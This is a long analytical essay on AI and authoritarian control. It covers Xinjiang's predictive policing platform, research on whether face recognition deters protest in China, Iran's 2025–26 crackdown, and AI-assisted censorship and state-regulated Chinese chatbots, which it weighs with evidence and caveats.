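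The Command's *Bulletin No. 14* (2017) says the platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to officials in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they were temporarily unable to detain. By the end of the week, officials had locked up two thirds of the people flagged, and the totals include no category for people they had cleared. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" in its reply to a media partner of ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that obtained them.

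According to the Command's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the platform drew another list from the 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app, selecting 40,557 with "harmful tags", such as a connection to an unauthorised imam. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that 32 of the app's users had joined terrorist organisations. If all 32 were selected, they were about one in 1,270 of the people on the list. This ratio doesn't measure the platform's accuracy, because the authorities were also looking for people who had shared extremist videos. Still, people on the list had to be proved innocent to stay free, because the bulletin ordered officials to investigate all of them and send anyone they could not clear to "concentrated training".

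A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) reports that exiles recognised 18 close relatives on it. One woman was in a camp because the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch called the number, her sister answered. Other detainees had studied the Quran without permission, travelled to another city or belonged to a generation that officials distrusted. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about a tenth of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these detainees of committing or planning violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of a relative.

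In a case of function creep, officials later used the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief and, in one county, to choose "politically reliable" people for a programme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. Human Rights Watch names China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, as the builder of the Xinjiang platform, while Kang attributes its software to another company, Landasoft. Both accounts may be correct, as a system of this size can have several suppliers. A 2020 procurement document shows that China Electronics Technology Group also built an IJOP in Yinchuan, outside Xinjiang, for nearly $43 million.

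### When a government accepts false positives

The Xinjiang documents support the prediction that a search for rare offenders will mostly flag innocent people, since the platform flagged huge numbers of people whom nobody accused of violence. They do not show that these errors stopped the government from using the lists. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government and now lives in Germany, told Kang that officials thought it "better to grab thousands of innocents than let a single criminal slip free".

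In the worked example, the first list contains 101 innocents for every target. If a government with this attitude considered a missed opponent more than 101 times as bad as a detained innocent, it would judge it worthwhile to detain everyone on the list and would have no reason to wait for better software.

Such a policy still requires a lot of staff and money. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers and connected more than 7,000 police outposts to the system. Even watching a few known people closely is expensive. According to the charges against the Yang family, the police spent about $37,000 on stopping their petitions. If the police spent that much on each of the 10,098 people in the example, they would need about $374 million, and nearly all of it would go to following innocent people.

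Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect false positives to cause a backlash, citing anger over China's pandemic health codes. Xinjiang suggests that a government can prevent or survive a backlash with enough local force. It may also worry less about anger among a minority than across the whole country. The political damage from a false positive therefore depends on who is wrongly flagged and what they can do about it.

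The essay argues more convincingly that officials distort the data. In 2019 an official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that after arrest quotas were introduced, officials arrested people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, tired or troubled by conscience, officials asked leading questions, such as whether a villager had been working in his fields, and recorded that everything was fine. In both periods, the reports sent to the platform reflected the officials' situation more than the villagers' behaviour.

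Human review in Xinjiang therefore did not work as an independent second check. Abliz said officers heard that "computers cannot lie", but when one former officer compared camera results with people's identity cards, he found that the cameras often misidentified them. Landasoft's engineers once had to fix a software error urgently so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. *Bulletin No. 14* also lists phones registered under the wrong names and dead people's identity documents still in use by others. Such errors undermine every check that starts from an identity number. The bulletin treated people as "risks within risks" if officials could not trace them or match them to their documents, and it ordered further searches.

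### Which tasks prediction serves

In the worked example, about one in 100 people on the list produced by the first test is a target, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole population. A security service with time for 10,000 interviews would find the list very useful, because it could reach 99 of the 100 targets without questioning the other 990,000 people. But the list is a poor basis for arrests if the service wants to arrest only opponents. How well prediction serves a state therefore depends on what officials do after someone is flagged. A brief, honest check can clear many of the people flagged by mistake, all of whom would be punished if officials detained everyone on the list immediately.

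Predictions can also give officials a justification for repression they already want to carry out, even when the predictions are inaccurate. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist whom the platform flagged for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, told Kang that the only reason the authorities gave for sending her to a camp was that her name was on the list. Human Rights Watch's Maya Wang called such platforms a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf". Their rules were simple enough for clerks to apply with card files, but the platform applied them to millions of records and made the results seem scientific.

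Prediction is least useful against people who have not yet decided to oppose the government. Some protesters decide only after a crowd has formed, and until then there is no plan, message or unusual journey for software to detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian point to the protests of November 2022 against China's pandemic controls, when a surveillance system built to identify individuals worked poorly against anger that many people shared. The police could still use the cameras to identify participants afterwards, and the authorities detained or pressured some of them.

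## Does AI surveillance deter protest?

The best statistical evidence comes from China. Conditions that favour protest led to less unrest in places where the police had bought more face recognition. But the effect is uncertain, and mass protests have broken out in China and Iran despite extensive surveillance. Iran's government put down the protests there by killing thousands of people.

Deterrence is hard to measure because a protest that never happens leaves no record. Police also buy more surveillance equipment where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison of cities might show more protest where there is more face recognition, even if the technology deters protest.

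### How cameras could keep people at home

Suppose a person joins a protest only if it is worth more to her than the expected punishment, which is the chance of being punished multiplied by how much it would hurt her. Once the police can identify people in a crowd from recordings, that chance depends mainly on how many cases officers and courts can handle.

Suppose a government uses face recognition to identify protesters but can handle only 500 cases, and it chooses whom to punish at random. Each member of a crowd of 1,000 then has a one in two chance of punishment, while in a crowd of 100,000 the chance is one in 200. Face recognition should therefore deter small protests much more than large ones. But most large crowds start small, so deterring the first few hundred people may prevent a large protest from forming.

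Deterrence depends on how risky people believe protest is, so governments gain by exaggerating what AI can do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff". They argue that the resulting obedience is fragile because it depends on people hiding their grievances, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, and because fear can turn to anger once people see the system fail. They cite research showing that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because someone who has stopped trusting a face-recognition system may still fear the officers who act on its matches.

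### What "AI-tocracy" measured

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition reduces unrest in China. They used 9,267 events of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They also collected 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 of the contracts with these firms. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

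The researchers first asked whether police buy face recognition in response to unrest. They compared prefectures, which are cities with their surrounding areas, quarter by quarter. Based on the paper's summary statistics, about 18 extra events of unrest were followed by 0.7 extra police contracts in the next quarter. In standard deviations, which measure how much a number typically varies, an increase of 1 in unrest was followed by an increase of 0.20 in purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the increase faded in later quarters.

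Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather. For example, anger over unpaid wages might spread across China on a single day, but a thunderstorm keeps people indoors in one prefecture while people in the next gather outside the government offices. If police in the second prefecture then buy more face recognition than police in the first, the unrest is a likely reason, since storms hit prefectures regardless of how keen their police chiefs are to buy it.

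The researchers started with 18 weather measurements, including rainfall, wind speed and visibility, and combined them with one another and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to keep only the combinations that helped predict local unrest. Thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere was among the three strongest predictors. Using only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the researchers estimated that one standard deviation more unrest led to 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations more police purchases.

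They then used the same weather measure to ask whether the purchases worked. Leaving out the control variables, the model is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is the total number of face-recognition contracts the police had signed by the end of the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather combinations predict. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The model also controls for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes from quarter to quarter.

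In the main estimate, b is 0.92, which is the effect of protest-friendly weather with an average stock of contracts. Because c is −0.23, the effect falls by about a quarter, to 0.69, when the stock is one standard deviation above average. The table compares this result with those for other purchases.

| One standard deviation more of | Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | about 25% weaker |
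| Police face recognition combined with cameras | about 62% weaker |
| Police cameras alone | no effective reduction in unrest |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals | about 5% weaker, not distinguishable from zero |

The researchers describe the combination's effect as a cut by half, although the published coefficients imply a somewhat larger one. The contrast with cameras alone fits how face recognition works, since recordings are of limited use if nobody has time to identify the people in them. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

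### How far to trust the result

The main estimate of c is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent level. It meets the 5 percent level when the analysis accounts for population. With a normal margin of error, the 25 percent reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50 percent.

The estimates also measure how strongly unrest responded to the weather, rather than the total amount of unrest. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others, while those with more of both AI and cameras had significantly more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Based on the published coefficients, the combination is associated with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable to protest than average. Police probably bought the equipment where they expected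 trouble, which would explain this pattern, but it also means that the figures cannot show how many protests were prevented in total. *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), an MIT news office article, quotes the researchers' statement that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

The weather method has weaknesses too. Weather alone predicted local unrest only weakly, so the method depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere. The estimates also depend on how the software randomly splits the data. The published estimate of the effect of unrest on purchases is 0.377, but the median over 100 different splits is 0.241, which is closer to the 0.20 from the simple comparison.

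The weather is close to random, but police departments had chosen whether to buy face recognition. A department that buys it may also recruit informers or track phones, and these could be what reduces unrest. The result held when the researchers accounted for police hiring, and neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained it. However, they did not separate the effect of face recognition from that of every other tool police might buy at the same time.

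The study also counts more than protests as unrest. Only about a quarter of the events in its summary table are protests, while about 30 percent are demands and 45 percent are threats, such as threats to boycott. The table's averages work out to about 19,800 events, more than twice the stated total of 9,267, and the main text does not explain the difference.

Because GDELT relies on news reports, a fall in reported events could mean that fewer people protested or that journalists heard about fewer protests. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally left local unrest alone, and that counts based on Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, were very similar. They also found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. These are good reasons to doubt that censorship produced the whole result, but police with better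 surveillance could still have become better at keeping witnesses quiet.

Even if the purchases did reduce unrest, fear may not have been the reason. Police could have identified organisers after one protest and jailed them before the next. Beraja told Dizikes that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest," but the contracts and event counts don't show whether people were afraid to protest or in prison.

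The contract records end in 2019, before the pandemic and before police could buy today's language models. The researchers say only that AI provides part of the state's power to coerce, and they deny that it is the main source of China's political stability. They have put their data in a public archive, so others can test the result with different measures of weather and unrest.

### What the contracts did for the firms

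"AI-tocracy" refers to a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the contracts help AI firms develop new products, and those products strengthen the government. To test the second step, the researchers looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security body in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, the Stanford research centre SCCEI's summary of an earlier version of the study, gives slightly lower figures of about three extra government products and four commercial ones.

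A police contract can help a firm by giving it money and access to large amounts of government data, such as faces from street cameras. The firm can then reuse what it learns in software for shops or banks. Firms without contracts did not appear to lose out, although it is unclear from the study whether the boom in face recognition drew people and money away from other technologies.

Any government contract might help a firm, so the researchers also compared firms with security contracts to firms whose first contract came from a non-security body in an equally restless prefecture. The firms with security contracts produced about ten more products. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the firm and the contract, the gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, because a large contract is one way police spending helps a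 firm. When they used weather to predict unrest, the gap was also about four products but remained significant.

The firms with security contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which is a large difference given that the researchers found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms. Product counts are a poor measure of quality, however, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new software as small inventions. They also did not test whether the new products made the police better at suppressing later unrest, so the last step in the cycle remains an inference.

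### Evidence of fear

Surveys could show more directly whether people are afraid, but many measure acceptance or trust instead. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2019 online survey by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel. Acceptance of face recognition was 67 percent in China, 50 percent in the United States, 48 percent in Britain and 38 percent in Germany. In an American study from 2024, less than a quarter of respondents trusted the government's use of the technology.

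Neither result measures whether surveillance deters protest. A Chinese respondent may accept cameras because she thinks they reduce theft, and still avoid a demonstration because of them. Another may oppose the cameras but be afraid to say so to a stranger. An American who distrusts the police's software may still go to marches.

Researchers could test this better by telling a randomly chosen group of people that the police will use face recognition at a march, then comparing their attendance with that of people who weren't told. This could endanger participants in an autocracy, so researchers there could instead ask about intentions with a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus "I would avoid a protest if cameras could identify me". Everyone reports only how many statements apply to them. The difference between the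 two averages estimates the share of people who would stay away, without revealing anyone's individual answer.

Police can use Sfera, the face-recognition system in Moscow's metro, to prevent protest more directly, by detaining people before they reach a demonstration. This stops people from attending whether or not they are afraid to. Police had reportedly used Sfera to detain 141 people as of 2022, and they also used it to arrest past protesters before holidays.

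Moscow has more than twelve million people, so 141 detentions is a small number, and the police could hold that many without much strain on their cells or courts. Each detention may also have frightened the detained person's friends, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home as a result. Russia also introduced harsher penalties for criticising the war in Ukraine in 2022, so even a clear fall in protest that year would not show how much the cameras contributed.

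### China's White Paper protests

In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" and state surveillance appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the protests their name. The sheets expressed dissent without words that a censor could cite or a text filter could detect.

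By then China had spent nearly three years tracking people's movements through health codes, a phone-based system that labelled each person green, yellow or red. A red code could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Earlier in 2022, savers in Henan province had tried to travel to a protest after losing access to their money in a banking scandal. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red. This could stop even people who were not afraid to protest, but officials could target the savers only because they knew who they were.

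Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such arbitrary controls helped cause the November protests. That is plausible, but the lockdowns would have given people a strong reason to be angry even if officials had enforced them with paper passes. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of pandemic rules so far. Strain on the economy and local administration contributed to this decision, and the protests may have too. The detentions that followed, and the suppression of public discussion of the protests, gave anyone considering another march reason to expect consequences.

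The White Paper protests are consistent with "AI-tocracy". Beraja and colleagues estimated that more face recognition weakened unrest on average, mostly in local disputes, and their model would still predict some protests in prefectures with a lot of it. The protests were also harder to deter partly because people in many cities were angry about the same policy at the same time, so each person could expect others to come.

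However, a list of famous protests will make surveillance look weaker than it is, because protests that surveillance failed to stop are visible and those it prevented are not. A list of arrests has the opposite bias.

### Iran's cameras and the January 2026 uprising

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair and bodies. In 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the state was using digital surveillance and "state-sponsored vigilantism" against dissent (Khan, *Iran using digital surveillance & vigilantism to crush dissent*). Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the dress code in public. They don't give the number who did so before and after the cameras arrived, so the cameras may still have deterred some women.

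A much larger movement began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the cost of living and the collapse of the currency. Protesters soon called for an end to the political system. The protests reached all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities, according to the UN mission's September 2026 report, summarised in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026). Security forces fired shotguns at people who posed no imminent threat and shot into crowds from rooftops. The mission concluded that many of the authorities' violations amounted to crimes against humanity.

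The number of deaths is disputed. State television reported the government's figure of 3,117 (De Ruiter, 2026, *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters*). A day later, Iran Human Rights, which had already documented more deaths, rejected this figure in *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026). The UK Home Office's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* lists several early counts, and *Iran protest death toll exposed* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) gives the later ones.

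| Who counted | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 21 January 2026 | 3,117 |
| Iran Human Rights, an organisation based in Norway | 22 January 2026 | at least 3,428 |
| Estimates cited by the UK Home Office | mid-January 2026 | about 12,000 to 20,000 |
| A human rights news agency cited by the UK Home Office | 28 January 2026 | 6,221 confirmed, 17,091 under investigation |
| Human Rights Activists News Agency | February 2026 | over 7,000, with nearly 12,000 cases still under verification |
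| Iran Human Rights | September 2026 | more than 4,200 identified by name |

The counts differ partly because they are based on different standards of proof. Iran Human Rights counts only victims whose identity it has verified and calls its total a minimum. Other reports put the toll above 30,000, which Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention as possible, but the verified counts are far lower. The UN mission could not establish a definitive number and had "strong grounds to believe" that the true toll was significantly higher than the government's count.

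The official list is also incomplete. Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران* reports that the list published by the president's office omitted 27 people on provincial government lists and another 20 whom state media had named. Even the lowest figure means that thousands died in the crackdown, though officials blamed many of the deaths on "terrorists".

Iran is strong evidence that cameras did not prevent an uprising, but weaker evidence about what AI surveillance can do in general, because the government had introduced the cameras to enforce a dress code, not to find organisers. A country with better cameras, more complete registers and more trained analysts might have identified more people before the crowds grew. But it would still have faced a movement that started with public anger over prices and needed little secret planning.

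Iran Human Rights found that at least 3,356 people were killed on 8 and 9 January, or 91 percent of the victims whose date of death it could confirm. The authorities cut off the internet across the country on the evening of the 8th. According to testimonies the organisation collected, many people who went out on the 9th did not know how many others had died the night before. The shutdown made it harder for protesters to organise, but it also kept them from learning about the danger, which weakened any deterrent effect the first night's killings might have had.

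The news agency cited by the Home Office recorded 42,324 arrests by 28 January, and security bodies had summoned another 11,026 people. If two million people protested, that would be about one arrest for every 47 of them. The published counts do not separate people police identified through cameras from those they caught in the street or found through informers, phones or hospital visits.

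## How does AI change censorship and propaganda?

An internet shutdown like Iran's in January 2026 can hide news of a crackdown, but it also stops shops, banks and the government's own supporters from using the network. Selective censorship avoids this disruption by removing some messages and leaving the rest, and AI makes it much cheaper to judge messages one at a time. Governments can also use recommendation software and chatbots to steer what people read without deleting anything. Most of the detailed evidence comes from China.

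### Four checks on one post

Suppose a chemical plant has been leaking into a river, and someone mocks the mayor by posting, "Congratulations to our mayor on a whole week without a fire on the river." A large platform may run up to four checks on the post.

A keyword filter compares text with a list of banned words. It costs almost nothing to run, and it also works on text that software has extracted from images and recordings. It blocks any post that contains a banned name, but it misses nicknames, deliberate misspellings and jokes that only allude to a banned subject. It also blocks harmless posts, such as a birthday greeting that mentions a forbidden date.

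A classifier is a machine learning program trained on posts that reviewers marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It estimates the probability that a new post breaks the rules. It can recognise a banned subject in unfamiliar wording, but it may allow a post that sarcastically congratulates a mayor, because most posts congratulating a mayor are sincere. It also performs poorly on posts about events more recent than its training examples.

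When a post about a leak contains exaggerated praise, a language model can connect the two and label the post as satire. It also follows written instructions, so a platform can ban a new topic by adding a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. It may still miss a meme that is only hours old, or mistake sincere praise for mockery.

A human reviewer may know things that are in neither the post nor the model. If the party dismissed the mayor last night, for example, mocking him may now be acceptable. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined about 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers. Employers still wanted people with "political acumen" and a sense for which news might become sensitive. They also expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. The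 advertisements don't show what share of posts human reviewers see.

### What the language model costs

The advertisements most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. A reviewer who judged a short post every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 22 days a month, would review about 63,000 posts a month. A language model has to read its instructions along with each post, which comes to 1,030 tokens, assuming 1,000 for the instructions and 30 for the post.

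| Who judges a million short posts | Cost |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers, wages only | $6,600 to $13,300 |
| Model at $5 per million tokens | about $5,200 |
| Model at $1 per million tokens | about $1,000 |
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | about $100 |

The most expensive model saves only a fifth to three fifths of the wages, because nearly all the tokens it reads are instructions. A platform could reduce this cost by having the model judge many posts at once, or by using a cheaper model. Weber argues in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025) that cheap models will help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power longer. He notes that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was up to fifty times cheaper to run than rivals such as OpenAI's o1.

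A platform saves the most by using the model between the classifier and the reviewers. Suppose it receives 100 million posts a day, and the keyword filter and classifier handle 95 million of them. Judging the other five million would take about 1,700 reviewers. A model at $1 per million tokens could process them for about $5,000 a day, and if it left 2 percent undecided, 35 reviewers could finish the job. This works only if the platform accepts the model's other decisions without review.

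### What documents and leaks show

China makes platforms responsible for what their users post, which creates a market for censorship tools. Ryan and colleagues describe how Tencent and Baidu, two of the country's largest internet companies, sell such tools to smaller firms. Baidu's system can block a post, slow its spread or send it to a reviewer, depending on the score a classifier gives it. Tencent's can check nicknames, group chats and announcements on workplace platforms. Platforms also push risky posts so far down search results and feeds that few people see them, and the author may not notice.

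Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own product descriptions, which show what they sell but are a poor guide to how well it works. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the report. The report also identifies commercial Chinese models' weakness in minority languages as a gap in the system. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory in Beijing that develops models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its website describes a planned "public-opinion prevention and control platform", but this does not show that such a platform is in use.

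A leak in 2025 showed how someone had instructed a language model to do this kind of sorting. China Media Project (2025), a research group, analysed part of a dataset that a blogger had found on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. The 300 GB dataset contained 133,000 pieces of content and instructions, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). The instructions told the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put each article into one of 38 categories. Military affairs, social developments and current politics had the highest priority. The articles, mostly from 2024, included advice for families of people whom the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

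The dataset's stated purpose was "public opinion monitoring", which means tracking what people say online so that officials or companies can respond. The instructions are for sorting articles by subject, and the published extracts contain no orders to delete them. The sorting was inconsistent, with reports of officials jailed for corruption appearing in two categories. China Media Project could not confirm whether Baidu had built the dataset or whether regulators had ordered it.

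OECD's *Massive Leak Exposes AI-Powered Censorship and Surveillance Behind China's Great Firewall* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes another leak, in September 2025, of more than 500 GB of documents and source code from Geedge Networks and related institutions. Geedge builds and exports network filtering equipment, and the entry lists Myanmar and Kazakhstan among the countries using its systems. Such equipment usually sits inside an internet provider's network. It cannot normally read encrypted messages, but it can detect where traffic is going, and machine learning can help it identify the traffic patterns of tools that people use to get around blocks.

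The entry's summary, which is AI-generated, calls the systems "AI-driven" without specifying which functions use machine learning, and blocking a list of websites doesn't require any. The exports matter most for governments that could not have built such a system themselves. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that AI helps these governments more than established autocracies such as China. But a buyer still has to find its own reviewers who understand local jokes and politics.

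### Rules for algorithms and chatbots

China also regulates the software that selects and writes content. Since March 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". As Anastasopoulos and Lian explain, companies must file key details and a self-assessment, and update the filing when the system changes. Major updates can lead to a security review. The regulator made the first filings public in August 2022, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

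The same rules require recommendation algorithms to "actively spread positive energy", which typically means praise for party policies and national achievements. A platform can therefore break the rules by promoting too little propaganda or by deleting too little criticism.

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

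A national standard from 2025 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. According to Ryan and colleagues, developers must reject any source of training data with more than 5 percent illegal or "undesirable" material. They must also test the model with questions from 31 categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and fewer than 5 percent of the harmless ones. A related set of test questions from 2024 classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

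### What Chinese chatbots refuse and leave out

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question to each model 100 times. Many of the questions were about events or people the government had censored. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in Chinese.

| Model | Year tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
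| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Either censorship or ordinary error in a weak model could produce such an answer, so the refusals are stronger evidence of censorship.

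The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Neither differences in training text nor a lack of technical skill in Chinese models would predict this. Both groups refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the groups. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules, though its academic origins may also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, and three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

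Ryan and colleagues showed models 200 images, most of them on sensitive subjects, and ran the same Alibaba model, Qwen, through two companies' services. Through Alibaba's international service, it answered fewer than 30 percent of the requests with sensitive images, and the typical error message cited "inappropriate content". Through an American service, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese (the script used on the mainland) and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. Alibaba's service therefore appears to add a separate filter, while the refusals on the American service probably come from the model's training.

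Alibaba's filter was also crude. It blocked 15 percent of requests in a control group made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

A separate filter would also explain an incident reported in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. When testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it began with several scientists, but the whole answer disappeared as soon as the letters "Liu" appeared. People who run a downloadable Chinese model on their own computers can avoid such filters, but not the effects of the model's training.

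Some answers are slanted instead of missing. Ernie mentioned the government's persecution of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, when it was shown a photograph of one of the group's protests and asked about it in English, but in simplified Chinese it told the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". Newer versions are not necessarily more open. China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall* found that DeepSeek's May 2025 update defended China's claims in the South China Sea more emphatically than the previous version, although this finding rests on a single question. ChatGPT also used cautious wording fairly often in the image tests, so caution alone is not evidence of state control.

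### How state media reach foreign models

A government can influence a chatbot it does not regulate if the chatbot is trained on the government's news. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in a *Nature* paper, summarised in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). In a large public collection of web text used for training, they found state-scripted Chinese news 41 times as often as Chinese-language Wikipedia entries. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the same official phrases, and models had memorised some of them.

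The researchers then gave a model extra training on state-scripted news and compared it with a model given extra training on other Chinese text. The model trained on state-scripted news gave more pro-government answers. This is good evidence that such text can change a model, but it is harder to tell how much it has changed any commercial chatbot, because AI companies do not give researchers access to their training data. The researchers also compared models' answers in the languages of 37 countries and found that a government's influence was clearest in its country's main language.

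State media can make up a large share of the text available in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) put state media's share of Uyghur web data at 17.8 percent. That figure may include foreign broadcasters as well as Chinese ones, since the study covers state media from many countries.

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up state media when they answer. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which news outlets seven AI systems cite and found no clear preference for state media overall. But when people asked in their country's own language, state-controlled outlets received 16.7 percent of the citations to that country's outlets, compared with 6.0 percent in English. The systems cited state outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic, mainly because they cited the commercial outlets less than their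 traffic would predict. State outlets received about their expected share.

Readers may not notice where a chatbot's answer came from. Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, said that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Someone who would distrust a claim in a state newspaper may accept it from a chatbot.

### How censorship feeds surveillance and spoils its data

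A platform that blocks a post can also identify the account that tried to publish it. Ryan and colleagues report that Tencent's system gives users risk scores, increases penalties for repeated violations and keeps detailed logs. Baidu says it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases, which involved fraud and cybercrime. Platforms could use the same procedure to give the police the names of political critics.

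People often ask chatbots things they would not post in public, and those questions create another record. The 2025 standard calls for providers to set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden questions, so providers have to keep track of who asks them. Chinese rules for generative AI also include identity verification, which makes it easier to connect a question to a real person.

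Censorship also removes information that the state might want. Suppose 1,000 workers are angry about unpaid wages. Six hundred of them each post a complaint online, and the platform deletes 550 of the posts. A company that collects public posts for a local government finds only 50 complaints. The platform can still count all 600 if it keeps copies of what it deletes. But neither count includes the 400 workers who were too afraid to post, so even a government with access to every deleted post still faces the dictator's information problem.

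Training on censored text can also make a model worse at censorship. Pan and Xu note that decades of deletion have left little about protests and other collective action in Chinese online text. A model that has never read about the Tiananmen Square massacre may not recognise a veiled joke about it. A censor could solve this by training a separate, private model on forbidden material, but someone would have to collect and label that material first.

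### Where control still fails

People can get past some filters by moving to private chats, using coded language or talking in person, but this makes it harder to reach strangers. Censorship can therefore limit the spread of a protest even when everyone involved knows how to evade it. Deleting a post can have the opposite effect, because people who saw it before it disappeared may conclude that it was important.

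Carrozza and colleagues note that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, has counted more incidents even as digital controls have grown. They accept that surveillance may still suppress some dissent. The count may have risen because the project got better at finding protests, but it does show that automated censorship has not stopped people from protesting over wages, land and pollution.

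Governments can still shut down the whole network when selective filters are too slow. A shutdown requires no AI, and it cuts off the messages that surveillance software would otherwise read.

There is little evidence that AI propaganda changes what people in autocracies believe. The tests that Princeton SPIA describes measured what models wrote, and Pan and Xu measured refusals and errors, but neither shows what readers believed afterwards. Carrozza and colleagues write that Chinese citizens increasingly struggle to tell reliable information from propaganda, but they describe no survey or experiment testing this.

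Researchers could test whether state-regulated chatbots change people's beliefs by randomly giving some people a chatbot that follows the official line and others one that does not, then questioning both groups a few weeks later. Answers to factual questions, such as who Liu Xiaobo was, would be easier to interpret than answers about support for the government, which frightened people may not give honestly. For now, there is much better evidence that state-regulated chatbots withhold information than that they persuade people.

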